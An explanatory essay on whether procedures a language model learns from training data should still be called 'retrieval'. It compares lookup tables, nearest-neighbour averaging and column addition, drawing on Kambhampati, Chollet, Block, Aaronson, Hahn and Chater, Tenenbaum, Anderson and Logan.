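# Whether mechanisms learned from training examples still count as retrieval

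## What is the dispute about?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write programs, answer exam questions and produce plans that look reasoned out. Researchers disagree about how the models do it. Some hold that a model retrieves, meaning that it pieces an answer together, loosely and without guarantees, from its training text, and that the result sometimes passes for reasoning. Others hold that training leaves working procedures inside a model, which it can run on inputs unlike anything in that text. Finding such a procedure inside a trained network doesn't settle the dispute, even for the task in question, because a defender of the retrieval view can reply that the procedure itself came from the training data, so running it is also retrieval. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what "retrieval" means.

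### What a language model keeps from its training

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Mathematically, the model is a function $p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, which gives the probability of token $x_n$ given the tokens before it. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities for any given text. A large model has billions of them.

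Training is the search for good weights, starting from more or less random ones. The training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. These adjustments aim to reduce $-\sum_n \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually came next.

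This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. According to the Berkeley course slides *Inference-Time Compute and "Reasoning" Models* (CS 288, 2026), developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples (here, instructions paired with good responses). They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

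Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model keeps no training text as such. When a user types a question, the computer combines numbers that encode the question with the weights through repeated multiplication and addition, without opening any document. (Some products attach a search engine, but it is separate from the model.) The weights could not hold a full copy of the training text, because the text is far larger than the model, as kripken, a computer scientist who blogs under that name, points out in a June 2026 post. Models can recite some passages word for word, but even a recited passage exists in the model only as a tendency of the weights to produce those tokens in that order. So "retrieval" here cannot mean fetching a stored document, and the people who use the word for language models know this.

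### Approximate retrieval

The name "approximate retrieval" comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" and says their strength is a universal form of approximate retrieval. A database returns the exact record that matches a query, but a language model, on his account, rebuilds a likely completion of the prompt word by word, with no guarantee of reproducing any record exactly, even a complete answer that was in its training text. He attributes both the models' charm and their best-known fault to this mixing and matching, which produces things nobody wrote, some of them welcome and some of them false.

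An n-gram model predicts the n-th word from the n−1 words before it. The classic version does so by counting how often each word followed each context in a body of text. By Kambhampati's reckoning, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3001-gram model. Counting doesn't work at that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token contexts has about 14,000 digits, and practically none of those contexts occurs in any collection of text. The network therefore needs some other way to make predictions from contexts that never came up in training, and the phrase "on steroids" stands for that method, whatever it is. The n-gram label specifies how far back the model looks but not how it gets from the context to the prediction, which is the point in dispute. The phrase "word by word" doesn't specify this either, since a network that used a flawless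 method of addition would also output the digits one at a time.

Kambhampati also describes the models using a distinction popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising a face or completing "two plus two". System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 38 by 46 or checking whether the steps of a plan fit together. Kambhampati considers a language model a giant external System 1, a memory whose contents may differ from the originals. He says principled reasoning belongs to System 2 and often requires a search through many combinations. He sees nothing in how people train or use these models to suggest that they are capable of such reasoning.

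Planning is his main example. A planner needs knowledge of the domain (which actions exist, what each requires, and what each changes) and must assemble it into a sequence whose steps don't undo one another. He argues that models are good at supplying the knowledge, and that many papers mistake this for the ability to assemble a plan. In his group's tests, GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, got about 30% of its plans right in Blocks World, a standard toy domain about stacking blocks. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers renamed the actions and objects.

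Kambhampati reports that his group's limited attempts to fine-tune models on planning problems and their solutions brought no significant improvement, though he grants that more data and effort might. But he discounts any such improvement in advance, writing that fine-tuning only converts planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval", which he calls "akin to" memorisation or compilation from System 2 to System 1. A learner driver who at first thinks through every gear change, and a year later changes gear without thinking, has gone through something like the human version of this compilation. An earlier version of the essay, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, makes the point about fine-tuning without the comparison to compilation.

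His remark concerns fine-tuning on planning problems, and he does not extend it there to everything a network learns. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to "reasoning models", which are trained to write a long run of intermediate tokens before answering. A program called a verifier checks the answer, and training then shifts the weights towards outputs that ended correctly. The paper describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. This extends the idea to one more kind of training, but not to every mechanism in every network.

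Kambhampati has a serious reason for discounting the success of fine-tuned models. He recalls the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something from the answer when the question was new, but now that candidates practise on banks of such questions, a right answer mostly confirms that they practised. He suspects the same of a model with enough fine-tuning. It may no longer need to assemble a plan, because its training already included a case that "pretty much corresponds" to the new problem. This is a claim about what happens when the model answers, and it could turn out false, since a fine-tuned model might solve problems that have no close counterpart among its examples.

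### Learned formulas and stored programs

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, also describes language models as retrieval, but for a different reason. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) treats a language model as a probability model fitted to text. Prompting it draws a sample from the distribution of text that follows such a prompt. Since the training text may well not contain the prompt, the model has to smooth, which means treating contexts that look different as similar and pooling what came after them. Smoothing lets the model reply sensibly to an unfamiliar prompt, but it also discards distinctions, which is part of why the model loses information. Shalizi concludes that these systems are "a new form of information retrieval" more than they are minds, that they are better compared to a library's card catalogue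 than to an intelligent agent, and that they do not reason or plan.

Shalizi expanded the post into a talk in March 2026, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, which adds "synthesis" to "retrieval". In the full slides, which the economist Brad DeLong (2026) reposted under the same title, Shalizi grants that models memorise some of their training text. But he says that they can't memorise all of it, and that they produce things they could never have memorised. He explains this by saying that they have learned formulas, meaning templates, genres, conventions and other recurring patterns, like those from which oral poets built epics.

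A formula is different from a stored text. Someone who has learned how job applications go can write one for a job that did not exist last year. Why would this count as retrieval? Part of Shalizi's case rests on influence functions, a technique Roger Grosse and colleagues used in 2023 to estimate how much individual training documents affect a given response. These estimates help trace where a response came from, but they don't show how the model produced it. Shalizi's case doesn't require them to, since he wrote in the 2025 post that his argument doesn't depend on the details of the models' innards. He does make one claim about mechanism that experiments can check. He says in the slides that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, often learn shortcuts, and that these work very badly on inputs unlike the training data.

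François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing how systems cope with unfamiliar tasks, goes further in treating procedures as something a model retrieves. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) compares a language model to a database whose contents form a continuous space, so a query can land between stored items and return a blend. Much of what the model stores is programs, functions that turn one text into another. When a user asks for a poem rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key to a program, which the model fetches and runs with "Shakespeare" and the poem as inputs. Slightly different wording fetches a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same, which is why rephrasing a request can change the result.

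In Chollet's picture, a model fetches a program and then runs it on an input that may be new, such as a poem someone wrote this morning. Only the fetching is retrieval in any ordinary sense. Chollet expects networks to contain working procedures, so finding one would not contradict his view. He doubts whether a model can put together a program that it does not already have.

### The compilation reply

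A defender of approximate retrieval can take the remark about fine-tuning much further than Kambhampati did. Researchers sometimes look inside a trained network and find more than stored text. For example, kripken cites work on networks that learned from records of chess games and were found to represent the board internally. The defender can answer such findings with what we might call the compilation reply.

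1. Whatever a trained network does with an input, it does by means of its weights.
2. Training set those weights by fitting them to examples.
3. So training compiled any procedure in the network from examples.
4. To run something that training compiled from examples is to retrieve from those examples.
5. Therefore a network that runs a learned procedure is still retrieving.

Hardly anyone would dispute the argument through step 3. If a language model started from random weights and was then trained on an enormous amount of text, it is fair to say that its procedures came from the data. One could raise the minor objections that engineers choose a network's architecture, which shapes what it can learn, and that the examples need not come from humans. AlphaZero, a chess system that kripken mentions, learned from games against itself.

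The dispute is about premise 4, where "retrieve" can have two meanings. On the origin reading, an ability counts as retrieval if it came from training examples, so premise 4 is true by definition. On the process reading, retrieval is an operation the network carries out while it answers, in which it finds stored items and returns or blends them. Premise 4 is then a factual claim about what happens inside the network, and it may be true of some networks but not others.

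An example from the writer Ted Chiang's 2023 essay on ChatGPT, which kripken discusses, pulls the two readings apart. Take a text file that contains a million worked sums. The most compact way to store it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which can then reproduce every line of the file and also do sums that the file never contained. The calculator came from the file, so by origin it retrieves. By process it does not. Anyone who followed it step by step would see it add digits and carry, and would never see it look up a line or average the answers of similar lines. (Chiang did not think that the models of 2023 had got that far.)

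The compilation reply is persuasive only while it is unclear whether "retrieval" describes where an ability came from or how it works. If it describes origin, the conclusion is true but says only that learned abilities are learned. A pupil who learned long division from worked examples would also be retrieving every time she divided, so the word would no longer distinguish retrieving from reasoning. If it describes process, the conclusion would be a real discovery about the network, but the fact that the network was trained can't establish it, because training could in principle have produced either a table of answers or a method for calculating them.

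A defender can also draw on a preprint that kripken quotes, in which Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel liken networks to databases and hold that both "exclusively house data". If a procedure is only compressed data, then perhaps running it and consulting the data are the same thing described in different words. Kripken accepts that the two descriptions are equivalent but draws the opposite conclusion, because the same data can be compressed in many ways, each of them is an algorithm, and the data do not determine which one a network will use. That seems right, and it means that, as on the process reading, one still has to examine the network to find out which algorithm it uses.

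Defenders of retrieval can also fall back on a point Kambhampati makes independently: a shortcut that usually works is not reasoning unless whoever uses it can establish from first principles that the answer is correct. Much of what a network learns may consist of heuristics, partial rules that are right on a range of inputs but carry no guarantee beyond it. A model can apply a heuristic without looking anything up, so showing that its process is more than retrieval would not by itself show that it reasons as Kambhampati defines the term.

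### What turns on the answer

The practical difference appears on inputs unlike the training data. Kripken imagines betting money on a game against a chess program. If the program only has a list of memorised positions, the player can win by making odd moves until the game leaves the list, after which the program will blunder. If it calculates ahead, odd moves are no use, but a player who knows that it looks three moves deep can prepare a threat that takes four. If it scores positions by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook, it can score any board, including boards no one has ever reached, but it will go wrong where the placement of the pieces matters more than their number. All of these programs might play equally well in familiar openings, and knowing that each was built from past games would not help the person placing the bet.

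One claim about how language models work has already been tested in this way. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), Chollet summed up his picture of language models as "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that such a system can reach any level of skill at any task with suitable training data, but cannot adapt to a new task. Scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles had fitted this view well, as GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

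Chollet concluded that o3 could do something its predecessors could not, which was to recombine what it had learned into a new program for each task, probably by searching through possible chains of written-out steps. He called the details speculation and noted that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, with an effect nobody had yet measured. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) then named the "refinement loop", in which a system improves a program step by step for a single task, as the defining theme of that year's competition. Chollet's claim about process had ruled out a result that then occurred, and he changed his account of the newer systems in response. The origin reading fits the 5% and 87.5% scores equally well, since both models got their weights from training.

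## What separates a lookup table, a comparison with neighbours and a reusable procedure?

If "retrieval" names an operation that a network carries out while it answers, then someone looking inside the network needs to know what that operation and its alternatives look like. Adding whole numbers is a good test case because everyone knows the right answers, and several quite different ways of building an adding machine give the same answers for most of the sums anyone is likely to try.

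### Three ways to add 47 and 48

A lookup table has one entry for each input it can handle. A table for adding two numbers of up to two digits runs from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The machine finds the entry for 47 + 48 and copies the answer, 95. Allowing one more digit in each number multiplies the number of entries by 100, so a table for numbers of up to $n$ digits needs $10^{2n}$ entries. For twenty digits that is $10^{40}$, and a machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need more than $10^{23}$ years to finish.

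Nearest-neighbour interpolation also relies on stored sums, but it can answer a sum that isn't stored by copying or averaging the answers of the most similar stored examples. Suppose 47 + 48 is missing, but the machine has 46 + 48 = 94, 48 + 48 = 96, 47 + 47 = 94 and 47 + 49 = 96. The average of the four answers is 95, which is right. Copying a single neighbour would have given 94 or 96. Averaging works here because sums change evenly, so the two answers that are one too low cancel out the two that are one too high.

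The same machine can fail when it has to give only the last digit of a sum. For 4 + 5, the nearest examples are 3 + 5 and 4 + 4, which end in 8, and 5 + 5 and 4 + 6, which end in 0. Those last digits average 4, but the right answer is 9. More examples wouldn't help, because these are already the closest possible. Averaging doesn't work here because sums with similar inputs can have last digits that are far apart. An average also can't fall outside the range of its examples, so a machine that averages the stored sums of every pair of two-digit numbers will never answer more than 198, whatever it is asked to add.

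A reusable procedure is a fixed set of steps that builds the answer from parts of the input. Column addition, for example, needs a small table with an entry for every pair of digits, with or without a carry, so 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry gives the digit to write and the carry to pass on. To add 47 + 48, a machine looks up "7, 8, no carry", writes 5 and carries 1. It then moves one column to the left, looks up "4, 4, carry" and writes 9. For longer numbers, it repeats these steps until the digits run out, then writes any remaining carry. It can add two twenty-digit numbers with the same 200 entries, using twenty lookups.

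In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition*, experts build calculators by storing sums, and some hope to get "real addition" once they have stored enough. 10,000 entries would be enough to add any pair of two-digit numbers correctly, and no test on those numbers could distinguish the table from column addition. The experts could never finish storing the sums of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

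### A table that holds a conversation

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary lookup table that can hold a conversation. Programmers list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would have a sensible reply to anything.

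Block uses the example against behaviourists, who define intelligence by what a system can do. If he is right, two systems could reply equally sensibly to every remark while only one of them is intelligent, because of how each produces its replies. The process reading of "retrieval" also depends on the idea that systems that behave alike can work differently.

Block also rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as a child's intelligence is the child's although the parents contributed to it. The lookup table is different because, when it makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block's objection is that each output existed before anyone asked for it, not that people created the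 machine.

Block assumes $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about a hundred sentences in an hour of conversation, so the list would contain $10^{1500}$ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He accepts this because he only needs the machine to be logically possible. Storing the conversations as a tree, so that those with the same opening share a branch, would shrink the list but, he notes, wouldn't make the machine more intelligent. He grants that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, since the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

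In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) takes the table's size more seriously. He allows each conversation up to $10^{20}$ bits, which he considers generous. A table of all such conversations is finite, so a program could in principle use one to give the right replies and pass for human. But the table would not fit in the observable universe, and it grows exponentially, with each further exchange multiplying its size. Complexity theory, Aaronson's field, studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It distinguishes exponential growth (like $2^n$) from polynomial growth (like $n$ or $n^2$), a gap he likens to the one between counting up to a thousand-digit number and writing it down.

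Aaronson also discusses John Searle's argument that a man following a rule book could converse in Chinese without understanding any. Searle's critics replied that this picture suggests something simple-minded, like a giant table. If the program is instead compact and efficient, they said, the natural explanation is that it contains abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but takes no position on whether a difference in size could decide whether a machine has a mind. Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) goes further, arguing that even adding numbers, which is much simpler than conversing in Chinese, requires the appropriate mental qualities. A list of twenty ten-digit numbers can take $10^{200}$ forms, so a book that fits into a room can't list every answer and has to tell its reader how to add.

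The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes a passage in which Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument". He says that a machine would need a separate arrangement of its parts for each thing it did, and that it could not in practice have enough of these arrangements. He did not allow for a machine that runs a general method.

The size argument does not depend on any view of what a mind is. A full table of sums for pairs of twenty-digit numbers would need about $10^{40}$ entries, which is $10^{28}$ times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. If such a network added these numbers reliably, it could not be reading the answers from a full table. This conclusion is about as firm as any in the subject, but it excludes only the full table. The network might still be comparing each new sum with a smaller set of stored examples.

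### How a stored item meets a new one

Psychologists spent decades on this question as it applies to people. Exemplar theories hold that we classify a new thing by its similarity to remembered instances, and rule theories hold that we apply general conditions to it. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, tried to define the difference because each kind of theory seemed able to mimic the other.

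Rules and similarity comparisons can easily be made to imitate each other. A procedure for calculating similarity is itself a rule, and any rule can be turned into a similarity measure by counting two inputs as alike if the rule gives them the same output and unlike otherwise. Under such a measure for addition, the closest neighbours of 47 + 48 include 50 + 45, and copying that neighbour's answer gives 95. This method always gives the right answer, but finding the neighbours requires doing the addition first. Hahn and Chater exclude such measures by requiring that similarity depend on shared properties, come in degrees and be greatest for identical items. The measure built from addition fails all three requirements, although a measure that a network has learned for itself may be harder to dismiss.

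Their own distinction concerns how a system matches stored information to a new item. Under the rule that anything that barks and is furry is a dog, the match is strict, because an animal either meets the condition or doesn't. The condition is also more abstract than a description of the animal, since it ignores details such as size and colour. Someone who instead classifies the animal by its resemblance to a dog called Rex makes a partial match, which comes in degrees, between two equally specific descriptions. Strict matching to an equally specific description gives what they call a "memory bank", which is a lookup table. Some theories of prototypes combine partial matching with a more abstract description, such as a list of typical bird features, most of which a penguin has.

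The scheme works well for the three adders. The entry "47 + 48" fits only that sum, and fits it exactly. The stored sum 46 + 48 fits 47 + 48 approximately. The entry "7, 8, no carry" fits the right-hand column exactly, whatever the other digits are, so it also fits 17 + 28 and 907 + 308. The distinction depends on how the machine uses an item, not on what kind of item it is. In Hahn and Chater's example, one can apply the fact that monkeys like bananas as a rule to a particular monkey or use it as a precedent for gorillas.

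Hahn and Chater add that a system follows a rule or computes similarity only if it holds a representation of the rule or the instance and matches the new item against it. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without representing those laws, and similar rocks make similar splashes without the water comparing them. Hahn and Chater therefore conclude that standard networks trained by back-propagation (the method, still in use, that traces errors backwards through a network to adjust its weights) neither follow rules nor compute similarity. Such a network stores no past inputs, and activity flows through it without the input being matched, in their sense, to the weights.

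If they are right, nearly every network anyone now argues about neither retrieves nor follows rules. But they define rules narrowly, excluding "mere procedures", such as a pattern of inference built into a machine's workings and written down nowhere in it. A "reusable procedure" in the sense used here may be built in like that, as the loop of column addition could be. Their case against similarity also has a gap, which they point out themselves. Multiplying an input's numbers by a set of weights and adding up the products does measure similarity when all input vectors have the same magnitude. That was generally not so in the networks they had in mind, but most transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, so the objection applies less strongly to them.

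### One calculation, two patterns

Joshua Tenenbaum raises a different challenge in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), arguing that rules and similarity are special cases of a single way of learning. In his experiment, a hidden program accepted certain numbers up to 100. Eight participants saw one or more of these numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

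After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ratings for 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, as if applying a rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, as if judging similarity.

Tenenbaum reproduces all of this with one calculation. The learner begins with a stock of possible concepts, 5,083 in his model, some mathematical ("even", "powers of two") and the rest intervals such as 16 to 23. Suppose a concept $h$ contains $|h|$ numbers and the $n$ examples $X$ were random picks from it. The probability of getting just those examples is then

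$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

if $h$ contains all of them, and zero if it doesn't. Small concepts therefore gain on large ones as examples accumulate. The learner combines these probabilities with its initial preferences to get $p(h \mid X)$, the probability of each concept given the examples. To judge a new number $y$, it adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain $y$.

There are 50 even numbers in the range and six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example that fits both concepts therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four such examples favour it by $(50/6)^4$, about 4,800 to 1. A single concept then dominates the sum, so the answers look all-or-none. With the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are intervals of nearly equal size, and the four examples favour 16–23 over 15–24 by only $(10/8)^4$, about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals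 keep some probability, and adding them up produces a slope.

The full model correlated well with people's ratings ($R^2 = 0.91$). When Tenenbaum removed the preference for small concepts, he got a pure similarity model (0.74), and when he kept only the best concept, he got a pure rule model (0.47). So the pattern of a system's answers alone doesn't show what produced it, because a single mechanism can give answers that look rule-like on one occasion and similarity-like on another.

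This theory describes what the learner works out, though, and the steps could vary, as Tenenbaum acknowledges. He suggests that the brain may approximate the full calculation by running something like the rule model and something like the similarity model in separate circuits. The distinction would then still be useful for describing the process.

Emmanuel Pothos went further in *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005), defining a rule as a similarity judgement that involves only one or a few properties of an object. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, replied that this defines a process by something that follows from how it works, so that "evidence is elevated into a conceptual distinction". The objection seems right, since a machine that finds last digits by column addition and a table with one entry for each pair of last digits both ignore the tens.

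### Five things one can measure

The same warning applies to the criteria people use to tell the adders apart. Each measures a real property, and in the standard examples they all lead to the same classification.

| | Table of sums | Averaging neighbours | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage as numbers get longer | ×100 per digit | depends on how evenly answers vary | stays at 200 entries |
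| Intermediate results | none | distances to stored sums | a digit and a carry per column |
| Range | stored sums only | between stored sums | any length |
| Reuse in other tasks | little | little | long multiplication, for one |
| Effect of never having seen 47 + 48 | no answer | little, if neighbours remain | none |

Growth of storage measures how much more a system must memorise as the task gets bigger. This measure rules out the full table, but a method that only compares examples can need less storage than column addition. If the machine weights each stored sum by how close both its numbers are to those in the new sum, it needs only four examples: 0 + 0, 0 + 99, 99 + 0 and 99 + 99. For 47 + 48 the weighted average is exactly 95, and four such sums are enough for numbers of any agreed length. The averaging uses addition, but so does every artificial neural network. The same approach saves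 no storage when the task is to find the last digit of a sum.

A method that needs little storage can still be impractical. A machine that adds by counting upwards needs hardly any memory, but adding a twenty-digit number at a billion steps a second could take it over three thousand years. Block describes a machine that replies as you would by computing the paths of all the particles in your body. He thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, even though its storage need not grow enormously as the conversation goes on.

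To tell whether a system computes its answer or looks it up, one has to alter an intermediate result. In a sum, this means changing a carry partway through and seeing whether the digits to its left change. Observing the carries isn't enough, because a table could store the whole worked solution of each sum, and a machine that copied one out would display carries it hadn't used to get the answer.

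Psychologists use extrapolation experiments to test how people respond to cases outside the range they have stored. In one task that Hahn and Chater discuss, people learn to press a button for longer when a stimulus is larger. When they then see a stimulus larger than any before, they press for longer than they ever have. A system that copied the nearest remembered case could not do that, so Hahn and Chater count the result as strong evidence against similarity. They don't count it as evidence for a rule, since a network with one input and one output that multiplies by a constant would do the same. Conversely, failure outside a range doesn't show that a system uses a lookup table, since a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display computes its sums but fails on nine digits.

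Reuse measures whether one part serves several tasks. Aaronson has a similar idea of what it means to know something. He suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having an internal method that answers a large and perhaps unlimited family of questions in a reasonable time. This explains why someone can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 and still be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, since a fast way to multiply isn't a fast way to factorise. But a table of all products of two-digit numbers can serve this second task even though the method that generated it can't, because one can search the answers for 1591 and read off 43 and 37.

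Dependence on individual examples is the hardest to interpret, because an example can matter during training or while the system answers. Deleting one entry from the big table spoils one sum. Deleting "7, 8, no carry" from the column adder spoils 155 of the 10,000 two-digit sums: the 100 that end in 7 and 8, in that order, and the 55 with 7 and 8 in the tens and no carry from the units. Hahn and Chater propose a similar test for people. Someone who misremembers the rule "not red, or a triangle" should make widespread errors, while someone who misremembers one instance should make errors only on similar cases. In 1998 they knew of no one who had tried this. Deleting an example can also fail to reveal a comparison with neighbours, since removing one neighbour from an average of a thousand barely changes the answer.

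### How much may a procedure memorise?

Column addition relies on a table of single-digit sums, so a defender of retrieval can say that it is also lookup, only in smaller pieces. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) grant that following rules involves some memorising. Adding 42 and 57, for example, requires knowing that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9, facts they call "unit rules". For a machine that has only memorised that 42 + 57 = 99, the unit rule is that whole sum. They define a model as reasoning by rules if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them, and as reasoning by cases otherwise.

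The word "finite" barely helps with this distinction, because the table of twenty-digit sums and Block's list of conversations are both finite. The distinction depends on how easily training can cover the facts, which varies by task. Hu and colleagues used sums of numbers from 0 to 99, of which there are about 10,000. A training set can cover all of them, so a complete table would pass as rule-based. In practice, they use a different test. They leave a region of sums out of training and check whether the model still gets those sums right.

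Naming the capitals of the world's countries is a worse problem for the definition. It takes about 200 facts, roughly as many as column addition, and any large collection of text contains them. Yet nobody would say that a person who has learned the list is reasoning by rules. Column addition differs in how many questions its facts can be used to answer. A person can answer only 200 questions with the facts about capitals, but can use 200 facts about digits to answer $10^{40}$ questions about twenty-digit numbers, and more if the numbers are longer. A better definition would compare the number of memorised facts with the number of inputs they apply to, and consider how that ratio changes as the task grows.

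Even then, the criterion only identifies lookup tables. The machine that averages four corner sums can answer any sum of the agreed length from four memorised facts, so it would count as following rules although it only blends stored examples. To distinguish it from column addition, we have to look again at how the machine uses what it has stored.

Between the table and the procedure there is also no sharp boundary. Someone can do column addition on blocks of digits instead of single digits, treating 47 as one symbol. The table then needs an entry for every pair of blocks, with and without a carry, and the loop has fewer steps. For two twenty-digit numbers it works out like this:

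| Digits per block | Entries to memorise | Lookups per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,000,000 | 7 |
| 5 | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | 4 |
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2 |
| 20 | $10^{40}$ | 1 |

The last row is the lookup table, which needs no entries for an incoming carry. The rows above it all describe procedures, because they build the answer from parts and pass a carry along, but they rely increasingly on memory down the table. A network's training data limits which of them it could learn. A modest training set could supply twenty thousand entries, and some language models do read numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but no training set could supply $2 \times 10^{20}$ entries.

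The criteria conflict in the middle rows. For example, an adder that works on two-digit blocks has a separate entry for the pair 47 and 48. If that pair never came up in training, the adder will fail wherever the pair occurs, in numbers of any length, even though its loop is intact. A researcher who withheld those examples from training and saw accuracy drop would say that the network relies on cases, while one who traced the carries would say that it runs a procedure.

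## Is running compiled knowledge a kind of retrieval?

The main word in the compilation reply, "compiled", comes from computing. A compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions a processor can carry out, and the result is still a program. Caching is a different technique that stores finished answers for reuse. If training works like caching, then a trained network retrieves in the process sense, but if it works like a compiler, the word "compiled" doesn't support the reply.

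### One small function, compiled and cached

The following function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
total(n):
    s = 0
    for k from 1 to n:
        s = s + k
    return s
```

Calling total(100) performs a hundred additions and returns 5050. A simple compiler turns the function into machine instructions that perform the same hundred additions. A more advanced one replaces the loop with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving, however large n is. In both cases, the compiled program doesn't contain the number 5050 and computes it only when someone calls total(100).

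A cache keeps a list of a function's past results and leaves the function itself unchanged. After the first call to total(100), the program stores the entry "100: 5050", and the next time it looks up that entry instead of doing the addition. It has no entry for total(101), so it must run the loop. The computer scientist Donald Michie described this arrangement in a 1968 article on machine learning. He called a function with such a list a "memo function", the source of the programming term "memoisation". His memo functions had a rule part that calculates results and a rote part that stores them.

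If someone deletes the original loop, the compiled formula still gives 5151 for total(101), while the list gives nothing. A trained network is always in this situation, because it has no original program to run, only its trained weights.

Real compilers don't always separate calculation from retrieval cleanly. If a program contains the fixed expression total(100), the compiler may work out the answer in advance and store 5050 in the finished program, which is a form of caching. A function can also calculate from a cached value. For example, it can compute total(101) as 101 + total(100) by looking up 5050 and doing one addition. So even in computing, we have to inspect the compiled program to know whether it calculates.

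A bigger problem with the analogy to training is that a compiler starts from a procedure someone has already written, whereas training on sums starts from pairs like "3, 6" and "100, 5050". The weights may end up holding the pairs, the formula or something in between, and saying that training "compiled" the pairs doesn't establish which.

### What practice leaves behind in people

Kambhampati likened fine-tuning to compilation from System 2 to System 1, drawing on what happens when people practise. Psychologists have two theories of what happens, and they differ on whether running compiled knowledge is a kind of retrieval.

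In his theory of knowledge compilation, published in 1982, John Anderson proposed that practice turns facts into procedures. A beginner recalls a fact, such as a rule from a geometry textbook, and works out step by step how to apply it. With practice, steps that regularly follow one another merge into a single step, and the facts become part of the steps, so the person no longer has to recall them. In one of Anderson's examples, enough practice dialling a telephone number produces a routine for that number only, but most compiled steps apply to many problems, including new ones.

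Gordon Logan's instance theory, published in 1988, says that practice replaces a procedure with memory for past answers. Each time someone solves a problem, they store a separate trace of the episode. When the problem comes up again, the original method and all the stored traces race to supply the answer, and the person responds with whichever finishes first. More traces make an early finish more likely. Suppose each trace takes a random time $T$ to deliver its answer, with

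$$P(T > t) = e^{-(t/b)^k}$$

where $b$ sets the typical time and $k$ the spread. The chance that none of $N$ independent traces has delivered by time $t$ is this probability multiplied by itself $N$ times, $e^{-N(t/b)^k}$. That is the same curve with $b$ shrunk to $bN^{-1/k}$, so once memory wins the race nearly every time, the average response time falls in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$. If $k$ is 2, four times as many traces halve the time.

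Practice curves for many skills have roughly this shape, but Anderson could derive it too. A transfer test can distinguish the theories. If practice has improved a procedure, people should also be faster on new problems that use it, whereas if practice has only stored answers, they should be faster only on the problems they practiced.

Logan ran this test with alphabet arithmetic. People see an equation such as A + 2 = C and say whether it is true (it is, since C comes two letters after A). Beginners count through the alphabet, so larger numbers take longer. In a version that Logan published with Stuart Klapp in 1991, each extra letter added a little under half a second to people's response times at first, but only about a twentieth of a second after twelve sessions. When the researchers then switched them to letters they hadn't practised, the times again rose steeply with the number. Logan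 and Klapp also found that people could learn to answer about equally fast for all the numbers within a single session by memorizing a few of the equations. Both findings are what we would expect if the practised people were remembering answers.

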